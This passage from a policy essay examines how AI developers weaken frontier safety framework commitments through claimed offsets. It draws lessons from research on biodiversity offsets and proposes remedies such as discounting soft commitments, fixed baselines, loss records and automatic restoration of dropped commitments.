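Other developers had also weakened commitments before Anthropic's rewrite. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* compared the February and August 2025 versions of xAI's framework and found that the company had replaced "would" with discretionary language in several places. The reviewers caution that such a change may not reflect what a company does internally. xAI made the change six months before version 3.0, and OpenAI had added an exception for dangerous releases by competitors to its framework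 even earlier, so Anthropic could hardly have caused either.

The evidence so far doesn't support GovAI's fear, but it can't rule it out. Companies rarely announce that they are lowering a standard because a rival did, and ten months is a short time in which to see a change that many would make only when they neared a threshold.

### What happened to biodiversity offsets

Conservation has a longer record of what happens when people accept a certain loss in return for a promised gain. Many governments let builders destroy habitat if they create, restore or protect enough habitat elsewhere to leave nature no worse off overall, a standard called no net loss. Ecologists can then measure what the builders delivered at the other site.

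Quigley and Harper (2006), in *Effectiveness of Fish Habitat Compensation in Canada in Achieving No Net Loss*, compared destroyed and replacement habitats at 16 sites by the amount of algae, invertebrates, fish and bankside vegetation. About 63 percent of the projects resulted in a net loss of productivity, 25 percent had no net change and 12 percent produced a net gain.

The size of the new habitat explained part of the difference. On average, projects that lost productivity had replaced each square metre of habitat with 0.7 square metres, those that broke even with 1.1, and those that gained with 4.8. But the researchers calculated that even two square metres for each one lost would not have been enough for every project, because the new habitat didn't always work as well as the old.

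Zu Ermgassen, Baker and colleagues (2019) reached a similar result in *The Ecological Outcomes of Biodiversity Offsets Under "No Net Loss" Policies*. They searched more than 15,000 articles and found only 32 reports of measured outcomes, covering over 300,000 hectares of offsets. About a third of the policies and individual offsets achieved no net loss, mostly in wetlands. None of the four forest studies found success, although two-thirds of the world's offsets are in forests. Many of the reported successes are also uncertain, because most studies measured habitat area, not how well the habitat supported wildlife.

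They found no evidence that offsets succeeded when they merely protected existing habitat. Protecting habitat adds something only if somebody would otherwise have destroyed it. AI developers can make a similar claim when they promise to continue an existing practice, as Anthropic did with its disclosure of redactions in version 3.4.

The comparison with AI frameworks holds best for timing and incentives. In both cases the loss is immediate, the gain comes later, and the party that wants the loss usually proposes the offset. The comparison holds less well for failure rates, because a developer can write a report or hire a tester in months, while a forest takes decades to grow. The one-third figure is therefore not a sound estimate for Roadmap goals.

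AI offsets are also riskier because a developer has no legal duty to meet a soft goal, whereas the Canadian builders were legally required to provide replacement habitat. Nor can reviewers measure the loss of a promise to pause the way ecologists could count fish at both sites. If offsets often fall short even when they are legally required and measurable, an AI developer's promised improvement shouldn't get full credit in advance.

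### Discounting soft commitments

The obvious fix is to discount soft commitments by their chance of being kept. In the invented example, a screener who multiplied the new commitment's 10 units by its 60 percent chance would credit it with 6 units and flag the first swap.

However, someone has to supply the percentage, and the developer has an interest in a high one. A track record would help. Anthropic already attaches confidence levels to many of its goals, so outsiders could check over several years how often it meets the ones it is moderately or highly confident about. A developer without such a record should get little or no credit.

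A developer could also get around the discount by adding more goals. Two soft commitments at 6 units each come to 12, more than the 10 units of the hard commitment they replace. Conservation agencies openly do this when they require several hectares for each one lost, and Zu Ermgassen and colleagues found that large ratios were the most common explanation for success. But hectares of the same habitat are similar to each other. Ten goals about research and reporting might not stop a dangerous model even if the developer kept them all, and the discount wouldn't account for this because it covers only the chance that the developer keeps them.

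A discount is therefore more useful in an evaluation, where reviewers can also ask what each goal would achieve. For screening, requiring an offset to be at least as firm as the lost commitment is simpler and safer.

### Keeping the original baseline

A fixed baseline addresses the fourth step of the exchange, in which the old promise is forgotten. Reviewers would compare each new version with the original framework as well as with the one it replaces.

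Comparing each version with the original wouldn't help a screener who counts commitments at face value, since the invented framework stays at 30 units throughout. It helps only if reviewers also discount soft commitments. Suppose they do, and they tolerate a loss of up to 5 units. If they compare each version only with the one before, they pass all three revisions, because each loses 4 units. If they compare with the original instead, they stop the second revision, because the total loss has reached 8 units.

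A developer's original framework may be a poor standard for comparison, because some rules in the first frameworks of 2023 deserved to be removed. It also lacks good commitments that were added later. If a developer added a valuable test in its third version and dropped it in its fifth, comparing the fifth version with the first would show no loss.

A better baseline would contain the strongest version of each commitment so far. Reviewers could lower it for a particular commitment, but only after a full evaluation with published reasons. One such evaluation would be enough to remove a bad rule from 2023 permanently, and the developer couldn't gradually weaken a good rule through revisions that nobody examined.

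### Keeping a record of losses

To use such a baseline, reviewers need to know what has changed, and developers' own accounts often omit changes. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared every public version of twelve developers' frameworks with the change logs, marked-up texts and announcements that came with them. The developers' accounts failed to identify 64 percent of material changes on a strict standard (with a margin of error of about 5 percentage points), and 30 percent on a lenient standard that accepts a mention of the general class of commitments.

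Someone who relies on the announcements will miss many material changes. Such changes can strengthen a framework as well as weaken it, so these figures don't mean that developers concealed 64 percent of their losses. Zhu notes that European and Californian rules require developers to account for revisions but not to identify each changed commitment. A developer could therefore satisfy these rules with an account that leaves out a loss.

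A running record would list each weakened commitment, the offset the developer claimed for it, and what later happened to that offset. Anthropic's archive of Roadmap goals comes close to this format, since it lists the old wording, the target date and the result on one page. The company could keep a similar archive of the hard commitments it has dropped. One entry might show how staff access to unredacted Risk Reports grew and then shrank.

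The record takes little work to keep, and outsiders can keep one even if the developer won't. Much of that work is already done, because Zhu has released the collection of framework versions with digital fingerprints that make later alterations detectable. A public record would also give reviewers the data they need to set discounts, though it wouldn't prevent any exchange by itself.

### Restoring the old commitment

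The most forceful remedy would make each exchange conditional. If the offset failed, the old commitment would automatically return.

In the original version of the example, the developer was certain to keep its hard commitments. Suppose it swaps one for a soft commitment, and reviewers would notice a miss halfway through the commitment period. The hard commitment would then return for the remaining half and provide 5 units of protection. The exchange is worth an expected 8 units (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5), which is more than the 6 expected if the hard commitment never returned, but less than the 10 the developer gave up.

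The developer and its reviewers would have to agree in advance on what counts as failure. Anthropic's experience suggests that this should cover postponing a goal, narrowing it, declaring it broadly achieved or retiring it, as well as missing its deadline. If the goal serves as an offset, any of these should bring back the old commitment unless reviewers outside the responsible team agree that the protection is no worse. A short grace period would keep a trivial delay from triggering that return.

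This remedy would be least reliable when it was most needed. If the old commitment was a promise to pause, it would return only after the developer had trained the model it might have prevented. The developer would also have a strong incentive to revise the restoration clause before it took effect, just as it had revised the original commitment.

Restoring the original commitment when a developer misses a goal could also lead developers to choose easier goals. Anthropic might not have tried to outperform hundreds of outside testers if failure would have brought back a burdensome promise. The rule should therefore apply only to goals that a developer offers as offsets, so that developers can still set other ambitious goals without that risk.

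Restoring a commitment works best when the developer can resume it quickly, as with a testing schedule or a promise to notify the government. If a developer replaced its own tests with an outside laboratory's and the laboratory withdrew, the developer's staff could start testing again within weeks. For a promise to pause, reviewers would do better to examine the loss before allowing it.

Applying all these remedies would make netting much harder to abuse, but it would also remove netting's main advantage, because the screener would have to do most of an evaluation.
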